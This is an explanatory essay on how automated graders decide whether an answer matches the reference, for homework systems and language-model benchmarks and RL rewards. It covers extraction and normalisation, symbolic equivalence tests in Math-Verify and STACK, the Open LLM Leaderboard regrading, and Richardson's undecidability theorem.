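# Deciding when two answers mean the same thing, for automated graders

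## How an automated grader compares an answer with the reference answer

An automated grader is a program or model that decides whether to accept an answer to a question. It usually compares the answer with a stored reference answer, or key, and accepts it if the two count as the same. Online homework systems mark students' work this way. Developers of language models use the same kind of grader to train their models and to score them on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Their papers mostly call the grader a "verifier".

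Two answers can be identical as text, have equal value, state the same quantity, or mean the same thing in words, and two programs can behave identically on every input. These are all exact senses of "the same", and a pair that matches in one often fails to match in another. In the notes to *PRM800K*, a dataset of marked solutions to competition problems, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) call answer grading "difficult in general" and warn that their grader will sometimes reject correct answers and might accept incorrect ones.

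Suppose the question is "Solve 4x = 2", the reference answer is 1/2, and five replies are "0.5", "50%", "x = 1/2", "one half" and "2/4 cm". A teacher would probably accept the first, third and fourth at a glance, but question the percentage and the centimetres. A program has to follow rules. It extracts the final answer from the reply, normalises it (rewrites it into a standard layout), compares it with the reference answer and returns a verdict.

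### The four steps

A language model usually writes out its working before its answer, so the grader has to find the final answer in the text. The procedure in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), an evaluation of small models on mathematics, searches for the answer marker that the prompt asked for. If the marker is missing, fallback rules look for boxed expressions in LaTeX (the standard notation for typesetting mathematics), numbers, symbolic expressions and concluding phrases. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) describes a cruder rule that takes the last numerical expression in the response. Suppose a model solves 4x = 2 correctly and finishes with the check "x = 1/2, and indeed 4 × 1/2 = 2." The rule returns 2, so the grader compares the wrong number with the reference answer, even if all its later steps work correctly. A looser rule that searches for phrases and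 equals signs can extract intermediate arithmetic instead. Verma concludes that the extractor is part of the benchmark's definition, and that anyone who reports a score should also report the exact extraction rule.

Normalisation removes differences in layout. Hugging Face's open-source grader, *Math-Verify*, converts 10% to 0.1, "x = 1" to 1 and "10 cm" to 10. The same rules convert "50%" to 0.5, "x = 1/2" to 1/2 and "2/4 cm" to 2/4, and leave "0.5" unchanged. Math-Verify doesn't extract "one half" in the first place, because its default patterns match only LaTeX and plain mathematical expressions. The grading code in one training library, ModelScope's *trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* module, includes a function to convert number words. Small choices at this step can change the verdict. Some graders simply delete the per cent sign, so they compare 50 with 1/2 when the answer is "50%". Each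 conversion also discards information, so later steps can't take the centimetres into account once they have been removed.

A grader usually runs several tests in sequence, starting with those that need the least computation. Math-Verify checks whether the two strings match, then whether the two expressions have the same structure (so that a + b matches b + a), then whether the numbers agree to a set precision, and whether the difference of the two expressions simplifies to zero. All four surviving replies pass when compared with 1/2. The pipeline in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics examinations, runs string, numerical and symbolic tests, matches option letters, and sends the remaining cases to a language model. The grader in *SVR* (2026) accepts an answer as soon as any one of its string, numerical and fraction checks succeeds. With this design, an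 extra test can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so each added test leads the grader to accept some correct answers it would have rejected, and possibly some wrong ones.

cobi-inc's *Math Grader*, which follows the logic of the *PRM800K* program, is stricter. It uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to test whether the difference between the two answers simplifies to zero. But when both answers are fractions, it compares them as text, so 2/4 fails against 1/2. According to comments in the code, this is because an unreduced fraction should not earn the mark. The reply "2/4 cm" therefore fails this grader but passes the more lenient one, and the unit affects neither result.

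The last step returns the verdict, most often a single bit. OpenAI, for instance, offers developers string-check graders that return 0 or 1. A 0 does not show why an answer was marked incorrect. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* distinguishes a correct answer, a wrong answer, an extraction failure (the model wrote something, but the grader found no usable answer in it) and a hard failure such as a crash or timeout, but counts the last three as incorrect when it computes accuracy. Under Math-Verify's default patterns, "one half" is an extraction failure, and a score of 0 would not distinguish it from a wrong solution. If SymPy raises an error, Math Grader discards it and returns "not equal". The rules in *AutoVerifier* (2026) allow a third outcome, abstention, for replies that the grader cannot parse into the expected kind of object.

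### Equivalence relations, and how graders break them

Mathematics has an exact notion of sameness, the equivalence relation. Write a ~ b for "a counts as the same as b". The relation is an equivalence relation if it has three properties:

- reflexive: a ~ a for every a;
- symmetric: if a ~ b, then b ~ a;
- transitive: if a ~ b and b ~ c, then a ~ c.

An equivalence relation sorts answers into classes that do not overlap. If a grader compared answers this way, a question writer could store any member of the correct class as the reference answer, such as 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4, and the same replies would pass.

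Practical graders are mostly reflexive, because they first check whether the two strings are identical, but they often violate symmetry and transitivity. Math-Verify is asymmetric by design. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference answer is the interval. Hugging Face chose this because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn credit by copying the inequality from the question. Similarly, the program accepts a chain of equations ending in 101 when the reference answer is 101, but rejects a bare 101 when the reference answer is the chain.

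The running example shows that Math Grader's matching is not transitive. With 1/2 as the reference answer, it accepts 0.5. With 0.5 as the reference, it accepts 2/4, because only one of the two is a fraction and their difference simplifies to zero. But with 1/2 as the reference, it rejects 2/4. Changing 1/2 to 0.5 in the answer key would therefore change which replies pass, even though the two are equal. Numerical tolerance, the largest difference at which two numbers still count as the same, can also break transitivity. *SVR* sets it at 0.00001, so 0.5 matches 0.500008 and 0.500008 matches 0.500016, but 0.5 does not match 0.500016.

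### Equivalent given this question

When the reference answer is 1/2, a grader seems wrong to reject 2/4 if the question is "Solve 4x = 2", but is right to reject it if the question is "Write 2/4 in lowest terms". On the second question, a grader that tested only for equal value would give full marks to a student who copied 2/4 from the question.

Makers of homework software have long let the author of each question decide which forms of an answer to accept. A reply on the Mathematical Association of America's forum for WeBWorK, a homework system, explains a setting that requires students to reduce their fractions. *Require simplified answers in a fraction addition question*, a tutorial from the mathematics quiz company Wiris, describes a question where 3/2 is correct but 6/4 is not. Another Wiris tutorial, *Keep arguments unevaluated*, describes a question that shows an irreducible fraction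 and asks for an equivalent one that is not in lowest terms. If the fraction is 1/2, then 2/4, 3/6 and infinitely many others are correct, but 1/2 is wrong. A grader that stored 1/2 as the reference answer would have to reject an exact copy of it, so the comparison would not be reflexive.

How precise an answer must be depends on the question. 0.33 is correct if the question asks for one third to two decimal places, but wrong if it asks for the exact value. Whether an answer fits also depends on units and context. "50%" is an odd solution to an equation but a normal way to state a probability, and "2/4 cm" would be a clumsy but fair answer to a question about the length of a line. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle in a geometry problem although 0.5π and 90 are different numbers. It also gives the example of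 "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which fixed rules can easily fail to match.

A grader needs to decide whether answer a is equivalent to reference answer r, given question q. Many programs compare the two answers without considering the question. Math Grader's main function takes only the given answer and the reference answer, so it applies its rule about reduced fractions whether or not the question asked for lowest terms. *AutoVerifier* partly accounts for the question by including task constraints, such as units, in the comparison. All of this assumes that the reference answer is correct, which is not always true.

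### Counting the errors

In this invented example, careful human markers have sorted 1,000 replies into correct and wrong, and a grader then judges the same replies.

| | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 480 | 100 | 20 | 600 |
| Wrong replies | 20 | 350 | 30 | 400 |

In one example, a grader receives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. It returns a verdict on 950 and crashes or times out on the rest, so its coverage, the share of answers that get a verdict, is 95%. The grader accepts 480 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, which are false positives. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 480 out of 500, or 96%. The grader rejects 100 correct answers, which are false negatives, and returns no verdict on the other 20. Recall is the share of all correct answers that the grader accepts, 480 out of 600, or 80%.

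Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, argues for separately reporting coverage, the share of answers on which the grader gives a verdict, because crashes can otherwise make a grader look accurate. A grader that crashed on every wrong answer would accept none of them, so its false-positive rate would appear to be zero. Coverage also affects the other figures. Excluding the 20 correct replies on which the grader gave no verdict raises recall from 80% to about 83%, even though the grader itself is unchanged.

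A grader's precision also depends on how often the model being graded is right. Suppose the same grader marks a weaker model that gets only 100 of 1,000 questions right. It still accepts 80% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, which is 80 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so its precision drops from 96% to 64%. A precision figure is little help in predicting how the grader will do on another model unless it is reported with the share of answers that were correct.

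### The verdict as a score and as a reward

A benchmark score is the share of questions on which the grader accepts the model's answer, with a missing verdict normally counted as a failure. If p is the true share of correct answers, R the grader's recall and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the expected score is pR + (1 − p)F. The stronger of the two invented models gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, which is 10 points below its true score. The weaker one gets 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, which is 2.5 points above its true score. The measured gap between them is therefore 37.5 points, when the real gap is 50. Comparing models under one grader is safer than comparing scores from different graders, but the grader's errors still don't cancel out, and real graders may also err more often on one model's style of answer than on another's.

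Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same verdict to train the model. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more like them. In RLVR the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, while older methods relied on a second model trained on human preferences. The model in training is called the policy, and each response it samples to a training question is a rollout. The policy produces a group of rollouts for each question, and the grader gives each one a reward, typically 1 or 0. A training method then uses the rewards to update the policy. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each rollout's reward with the group average and makes above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term RLVR to the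 Tülu 3 training recipe and credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, with making the approach popular. Hugging Face recommends stricter settings when Math-Verify supplies rewards than when it only scores answers, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX. In TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, one reward component tests for symbolic equivalence if the user has installed Math-Verify and otherwise compares strings after removing whitespace. Under the string comparison, a policy that correctly answers "0.5" to 4x = 2 gets no credit if the reference answer is "1/2".

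## The same text after clean-up

The simplest test a grader can run is exact match, which accepts a reply only if it has the same characters as the reference answer in the same order. Exact match needs no mathematics and seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects any correct reply that is written differently, even one that only adds a full stop. (It does even worse on worded answers, because one fact can be phrased in many ways.) Most mathematics graders therefore clean up both strings before comparing them.

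### Exact match, normalisation and canonical form

Let N(a) be the text a grader produces by normalising an answer a. The grader accepts a if N(a) is identical to N(r), where r is the reference answer. Exact match is the special case in which N changes nothing. For any N, the relation N(a) = N(b) is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because string identity is. N can still group answers wrongly. The grader rejects a correct answer if N gives it a different text from the reference, and accepts a wrong answer if N gives it the same text as the reference. N produces a canonical form if any two answers get the same text exactly when they are equal.

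Fractions have a canonical form that is easy to compute. A grader can turn any decimal into a fraction, divide the top and bottom by their greatest common divisor, and make the denominator positive, so that 2/4, 0.5 and −3/−6 all become 1/2. For a polynomial in one variable, it can multiply out the brackets, collect like terms and list them from the highest power down, so that (x − 1)² becomes x² − 2x + 1.

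Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX code for one half, and the normaliser only removes differences in layout:

| Reply | Exact match | After normalisation | By canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `\dfrac{1}{2}` (same fraction, larger type) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `$\frac{1}{2}$.` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `\frac{2}{4}` | rejects | rejects | accepts |
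| `0.5` | rejects | rejects | accepts |

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) made string comparison workable by controlling the format of the reference answers. The answers to MATH's 12,500 competition problems follow set rules: probabilities are simplified fractions, coefficients have no multiplication sign (5x, not 5*x), and polynomials run from the highest degree to the lowest. The grader ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats a short list of variants as equal, such as 0.5 and 1/2, or the same factors in a different order. The formatting rules work like a canonical form applied in advance to the reference answers, but they don't restrict how a model writes its answer.

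Hendrycks and colleagues thought their rules covered nearly all the ways two answers could be equivalent in practice. Zhang, Li and Fan (2024), in *MARIO Eval*, checked this by marking one model's answers to the 5,000 MATH test problems by hand. The MATH grader agreed with the hand marking on 92.5% of the answers, so it got about 375 wrong. Two other graders of the time agreed on only about 86%. The MATH grader rejected −4(x − 3)(x + 3) when the reference answer was 4(3 − x)(3 + x), and "1,599.00" when the reference was "1599 dollars". The model had been trained on MATH's training problems, so it had probably learned to write answers in the dataset's format. I expect the grader to make more mistakes on other models' answers.

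Adding more rules helps only up to a point, because a rule that fixes one answer can damage another. Deleting the comma from 1,599 is harmless, but deleting the commas from the list "2, 3, 5" leaves 235. Deleting spaces turns the mixed number "1 1/2" into "11/2". No clean-up of the text can settle whether (1, 2) is a point or an interval. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their program identify the type of object in an answer before comparing it, and reached 97.2% agreement with the human markers.

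### How Math-Verify processes an answer

Math-Verify, whose comparison tests appear in the previous section, also works with types of object. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the program extracts the answer, converts it to a SymPy object, and compares that object with the one for the reference answer. It repairs faulty LaTeX during the conversion.

**Extraction.** The default targets are LaTeX and plain expressions, and the user can also choose literal strings, such as the option letter A. For each target, the program tries a ranked set of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. It starts with the last match in the reply and keeps the first match it can convert. The LaTeX target only reads code inside mathematical delimiters, so it finds an answer in `\[ x = 1 \]` but not in a bare `x = 1`. Hugging Face advises against combining the string target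 with the others because a search for option letters can pick up a stray "A".

The program strips typesetting commands such as `\displaystyle`, removes the box around the answer, drops units, and tidies spaces and dots. It also corrects common formatting errors, for example by changing `frac13` to 1/3.

A formal grammar then parses the cleaned code into a SymPy object. The program can now represent {1,3} ∪ {2,4} as a union of two finite sets rather than only as text, and it stores 0.333 as a decimal with three digits of precision.

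After the general tests for strings, numbers and algebra, the program runs tests for particular types of answer. It checks that two matrices have the same shape and then compares them entry by entry. It compares intervals by their endpoints, treats a ≤ b and b ≥ a as the same inequality, and accepts {1,2,3,4} as equal to the union above. A time limit stops computations that run too long.

For training rewards, Hugging Face recommends stricter settings that turn off the repair of malformed operators. An answer written as `frac13` could therefore be marked correct on a benchmark but receive no reward in training.

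Hugging Face calls Math-Verify the most accurate of three graders on MATH and reports that it gave a score of 13.3%, while the other two gave 12.9% and 8.0%. A higher score alone doesn't show that a grader is more accurate, because accepting wrong answers also raises the score. Checking the answers on which the graders disagree provides better evidence.

### Regrading the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard was Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, used 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. The prompt showed the model five worked examples, and the grader looked for a fixed closing sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The leaderboard took this format from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva model.

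In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the old grader with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 submitted models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports an average gain of 61 problems per model, or 4.66 percentage points. The gains were very uneven. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because they usually put the answer in a LaTeX box and the old grader couldn't extract it. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed substantially. On the overall leaderboard, many models rose by 200 places or more, although the top four stayed the same. The old grader's errors had depended heavily on each model's writing style, so they distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

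Hugging Face sorts the old grader's failures by the step at which they happened:

- Extraction: a model ended with "So it's \frac{1}{9}". The required sentence was missing, so the grader found no answer.
- Parsing: a model used the required sentence and gave the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. The parser read only part of it and returned 0.
- Comparison: the grader had both answers in usable form, but judged "k = 1" different from 1. It also failed to match 7√(1/2) with 7√0.5, because it never computed their numerical values.

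The parsing failure could also have produced a false positive, since the grader would have accepted that equation if the reference answer had been 0. Math-Verify may also make extraction errors. Hugging Face's table of repaired cases shows it extracting 4 from a boxed 41, which is either a misprint or a remaining bug.

Deducting marks for ignoring the requested format is reasonable if a test is meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, but MATH-Hard was meant to measure mathematics.

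The choice of extraction rule alone can change a score substantially. Verma used three rules to score the same replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%, and a looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) tries to separate the effects of extraction and comparison, using 4,000 replies from the same model to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model often gave only a boxed answer, as it had learned to do in training. A grader that looked for "Answer:" and compared normalised strings gave a score of 18.6%. Reading boxed answers as well raised the score to 78.2%, and switching to Math-Verify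 raised it to 96.4%. The post credits the last 18 points to symbolic comparison, which recognises that 2√2 equals √8. Some of that gain may instead come from Math-Verify's own extractor, since one of the post's examples is just 1/2 in large type inside brackets.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (the Minerva paper) found that adding SymPy to normalised string matching raised MATH accuracy by only about 1%. Its prompt included worked examples, which probably taught the model to write answers in the same form as the reference answers. A more sophisticated comparison helps more when the model's answers are written less like the reference answers.

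Those habits can also change during training. The post's developers trained Qwen3-8B to write more concisely, and it began to write plain "Answer:" lines. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.6% to 85.0% under the strictest grader but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% under Math-Verify, so the same training run could be reported as a gain of 66 points or a loss of 3. A second extraction pass for "Answer:" lines recovered 3.2 points, so most of the apparent loss also came from the grading.

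### Testing a grader with rewritten reference answers

When two graders disagree about a model's answer, somebody normally has to read it to find out which grader is right. Xin avoids this by starting from a reference answer and rewriting it in a way that can't change its meaning, for example by adding a space or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. The new version is correct by construction, so a grader that rejects it has made an error, and no human judge is needed. The method also works in reverse: change the meaning, and any acceptance is an error. (One grader accepted answers that were off by one when the numbers were large, because of its tolerance.)

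Xin applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four grader configurations. For rewrites that keep the meaning, and that the grader is supposed to handle, the results were:

| Configuration | Accepted | Coverage | Accepted when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| String, then numerical, then SymPy tests | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
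| Math-Verify, LaTeX target only | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The coverage column separates answers a grader failed to parse from answers it rejected, which a single acceptance rate would combine. The second grader accepted every rewrite on which it reached a verdict. It lost points only on answers it failed to parse, including every set and every unreduced fraction, so a better parser would help it but a better equality test would not. Math-Verify always returned a verdict and lost points by rejecting correct answers.

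The ranking in the table is less solid than it looks. Xin scores each grader only on the forms it is claimed to handle, so the graders are tested on different sets of answers. For the string normaliser, those forms exclude sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Counting these rejections would cut its acceptance rate from 95.2% to about 87%, level with the second grader. Xin also repeated the analysis without the 2,000 answers she had made up to fill gaps in the data. She reports that the order stayed the same, but the top two swapped places, with 88.3% for the second grader and 87.8% for the string normaliser.

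The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. A good deal of disagreement was to be expected, because one configuration read only LaTeX and the other only plain expressions. Xin takes the result as another reason to report the exact configuration with any score. She calls the LaTeX configuration the library's default, but the default in Hugging Face's documentation reads both LaTeX and plain expressions.

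Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures of the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% of those of the plain one. Both configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop or a line break followed it. These failures are much easier to fix than a LaTeX grammar. They are also a little puzzling, since Hugging Face lists spaces and dots among the things that Math-Verify cleans up. The printed examples have no mathematical delimiters, so the way the audit passed answers to the library might partly explain the failures.

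The 93% figure also depends on the mix of rewrites in the test. About half of the rewrites given to the LaTeX configuration changed whitespace or punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of those, and 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals. Sets made up only 3.8% of its failures because the test included few of them.

The same problem limits what the audit can show about real models, which don't produce all the rewrites equally often and may never produce some of them. If a model writes its full stop outside the box, for instance, a grader that mishandles a full stop inside the box won't affect the results. The 53.8% is therefore not an estimate of recall on model outputs, and converting it into lost benchmark points would require knowing how often each form occurs. For real outputs in mathematics, the survey by Gupta and Joshi cites an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based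 graders, with precision of at least 0.99, but those figures required judging which answers were correct. Xin's method is better suited to finding bugs, and a developer could rerun it after every change to the code.

### Choosing questions with only one written answer

A test designer can avoid much of this trouble by asking only questions whose answers have one obvious written form. The MAA's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is the best-known example. The answer to each of its 15 questions is an integer from 0 to 999, so a grader has little left to do once it has found the number.

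*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* shows that integer answers are easy to compare, but the grader still has to find them. On the 2024 AIME, where every answer is an integer, Qwen3-8B scored 73.3% with the string grader that could read boxes and 75.8% with Math-Verify. That gap was 2.5 points, compared with 18 on MATH-500. But the model scored only 5.0% on the AIME with the grader that looked only for "Answer:".

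In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to training. They wanted accurate rewards from simple rules, without the errors of formula parsers, so they selected competition questions and had a language model rewrite them to have integer answers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 questions.

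In the worked example, the original question asks for the smallest possible x when x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the answer is given as 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question adds that the answer has the form k − m√n for integers k, m and n, and asks for k + m + n. The new reference answer is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The original answer, 11 − 2√6, is wrong. Completing the square gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − √72, or 11 − 6√2. By luck, 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19, so the rewritten problem has a correct reference answer even though the original did not. But a policy that arrives at 11 − 2√6 gets the full reward for a wrong solution. In the terms used above, adding up the parts is a normalisation that gives unequal answers the same text.

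The rewritten question also has more than one correct answer. √72 equals 3√8, which fits the stated form just as well and gives 11 + 3 + 8 = 22. To make 19 the only correct answer, the question would have to say that n has no square factor greater than 1. A canonical form is still needed, but now the question has to specify it instead of the grader. *DAPO* reports that the rewriting was satisfactory "in most cases", so some of the 17,000 questions may have similar errors.

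Rewriting also changes what the policy is trained to do. The new question shows what form the answer takes and adds a final sum, which a policy can get wrong even after solving the original problem. The policy gets no reward for deciding how to present a result, or for writing an interval, a matrix or a formula correctly. Questions that ask for a function, an explanation or a proof are hard to rewrite so that the answer is an integer, and a developer who selects for easy grading will tend to drop them. A test with only integer answers, such as AIME, has the same gaps, so a high score on it is weak evidence about how a model handles other forms of answer. Ordinary datasets contain few answers in these forms. In the three that Xin drew on, including GSM8K and MATH, only 0.1% of the answers used set or interval notation, so she had to make up her own.

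## The same value: algebraic equivalence

Fractions and polynomials in one variable have canonical forms that a program can compute quickly, but most other formulas don't. A normaliser can't convert 2 sin x cos x and sin 2x to the same form unless it contains the identity that connects them. A grader can instead test whether the two formulas always give the same number.

Two expressions are algebraically equivalent if they have the same value wherever both are defined. To check this, a program subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference is always zero. This zero test is usually one line of code, simplify(a − b) = 0. For (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, the program expands the square, all the terms cancel, and 0 remains. The zero test requires less of the simplifier than a canonical form does, because the simplifier only has to reduce every expression that always equals zero to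 0 and can leave all others in any form.

If every rewriting step preserves the value and the program reduces the difference between the expressions to 0, it has proved that they are equal. If it ends with anything else, the expressions may differ, or the simplifier may lack a rule it needed. Graders normally return "not equal" whenever the result isn't 0, so a symbolic zero test with sound rules produces false negatives but hardly any false positives.

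### STACK's ladder of tests

STACK is a marking system for university mathematics, built on the computer algebra program Maxima. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* lists several senses of "equal", roughly from the strictest to the loosest, and the author of a question picks one:

- CasEqual compares parse trees, the structures of operations that the program builds from the typed formulas.
- EqualComAss ignores order and grouping in sums and products, so x + y matches y + x, but x + x does not match 2x.
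- EqualComAssRules does the same and also applies any extra rewriting rules that the author has switched on.
- AlgEquivNouns runs the zero test but leaves specially marked operations, such as a derivative, unevaluated.
- AlgEquiv runs the full zero test. It is the test that authors use most.
- SubstEquiv looks for a way of renaming the variables that makes the two expressions algebraically equivalent.
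- SameType only checks that both answers are the same kind of object, such as two expressions or two sets.

Suppose a teacher asks for the expansion of (x + 1)² and stores x² + 2x + 1, and a student replies x² + x + x + 1. CasEqual rejects the reply because the parse trees differ. EqualComAss can put the four terms in any order but can't add x to x, so it also rejects. AlgEquiv subtracts, gets 0 and accepts, and so do the two looser tests. Other replies to the same question part company with the reference answer at different points:

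| Reply | CasEqual | EqualComAss | AlgEquiv | SubstEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2x + x² | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| x² + x + x + 1 | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| (x + 1)² | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| t² + 2t + 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

When a question asks students to expand (x + 1)², AlgEquiv accepts (x + 1)² unchanged, so a teacher who wants the expanded version has to add a separate test of the answer's form.

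Maxima treats y as independent of x unless the dependence is declared, so it evaluates dy/dx to 0. With AlgEquiv, a student who answered 0 could therefore match a reference answer of dy/dx. AlgEquivNouns avoids this by leaving the marked derivative unevaluated.

Renaming is useful when a student may choose the letters, for example for the arbitrary constants in the solution of a differential equation. STACK accepts x = A + B for x = a + b by matching A with a and B with b. The program tries every assignment of letters (24 for four variables, 120 for five) and handles at most four variables. It wrongly accepts b − a when the reference answer is a − b, because swapping the letters turns one into the other. The question's author can prevent this by listing the variables that must keep their names.

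### Polynomials and Richardson's theorem

A question is decidable if some program gives the correct yes or no for every input in finite time. The zero test is decidable for polynomials. The program expands the difference between the two answers and checks the coefficients, since a polynomial with ordinary number coefficients is zero everywhere exactly when every coefficient is zero. Quotients of polynomials reduce to the same case because p/q equals r/s if ps − rq is the zero polynomial, provided neither q nor s is zero.

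In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no such program exists for a rather modest larger class. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, gives a compact statement. Take all the expressions that one can build from

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2,
- the variable x,
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one function inside another),
- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

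No program can correctly decide, for every expression E in this class, whether E is zero for all x.

*Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025) reports the computer algebra pioneer Joel Moses's recollection that the absolute value was controversial at the time. Without it, the theorem shows that no program can decide whether an expression is ever negative, which is a different question from whether the expression is zero everywhere. With it, a perfect zero test could answer the question about signs, because |E| − E is zero everywhere if E is never negative, and positive wherever E is negative. Such a test is therefore impossible. Leaving the absolute value off the list of permitted functions wouldn't help much in an exam, since √(x²) is the same function.

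The difficulty comes from whole numbers. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a method for deciding whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers, and by 1970 mathematicians had proved that no such method exists. A formula about real numbers can use sine to pick out the integers, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. So the function p(x, y)² + sin²(πx) + sin²(πy) reaches zero somewhere exactly when p(x, y) = 0 has an integer solution. A program that could always tell whether such a function reaches zero would solve Hilbert's problem. The survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) derives a version of Richardson's theorem from the 1970 result, and reduces the number of variables to one by using a curve that passes as close as you like to every point in a space of many dimensions. Richardson published his theorem two years before that result, so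 he had to start from equations with variables in the exponents.

Laczkovich (2003) later showed, in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, that undecidability does not require π. Using only sums and products of integers, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x · sin(xⁿ)), he proved that no program can decide whether such a function has a root, or whether it has a positive value. Laczkovich's *Elementary functions* proves that if the functions use sin(xⁿ) and cos(xⁿ) with no sine inside a sine, a program can decide whether there is a root in a given interval, provided Schanuel's conjecture about exponentials is true. It also states that the zero test itself is undecidable for elementary functions, at least if arcsin counts as one of them.

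Because of the theorem, a grader that handles every formula in this class must sometimes reject an equal pair, accept an unequal one or fail to return a verdict. Any particular pair still has a correct verdict, and a new rule or a human proof can often establish it when the existing simplifier fails.

The theorem also doesn't show how often failures happen. The expressions in its proof encode equations about whole numbers, and a student who differentiates sin²(2x) is unlikely to write one by accident. Most exam answers are polynomials, quotients, or short combinations of familiar functions, for which a few standard identities are enough. But someone can easily defeat the grader on purpose. Slides for the talk *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy* (Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin, 2009) give a "smart alec" expansion of (x + 1)². It has the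 usual x² and constant terms, but the coefficient of x is written as the largest n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. That n is 2, so the answer is correct, but the grader would need a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to establish this.

### Constants, and Cardano's expression

Richardson's theorem is about functions of x, and fixed numbers are an easier case, at least in principle. Richardson later devised a procedure for testing whether a number built with roots, exponentials and logarithms is zero. *Calcium* (2020), which describes a software library for exact arithmetic, explains that the procedure always succeeds if Schanuel's conjecture is true and would run forever on a counterexample. It never returns a wrong answer. For that reason, *What is a closed-form number?* treats the problem as more or less solved in practice, but according to *Calcium*, the procedure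 has apparently never been fully implemented. If the numbers involve only roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, a program can decide whether they are equal without relying on any conjecture.

A famous number of that kind defeats STACK's main test. It comes from the *Ars Magna*, Gerolamo Cardano's sixteenth-century book on algebra:

∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10)

The number is 2. Since √108 = 6√3, the numbers under the cube roots are 6√3 + 10 = (√3 + 1)³ and 6√3 − 10 = (√3 − 1)³. The cube roots are therefore √3 + 1 and √3 − 1, which differ by 2. The proof takes three lines, but the program has to recognize that the number under each cube root is the cube of a simpler expression. By STACK's own account, AlgEquiv cannot establish the equality.

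A student who gave Cardano's expression would probably be marked wrong. STACK's *Answer tests* lists three results (true, false and fail), but "fail" means that the test itself broke down, as when someone enters 1/0. If the difference between the two answers doesn't simplify to zero, the test returns "false", whether the student made a mistake or the simplifier failed to prove the answers equal. Richardson's theorem doesn't rule out a correct result here, because a complete method exists for this case, but the simplifier doesn't use it.

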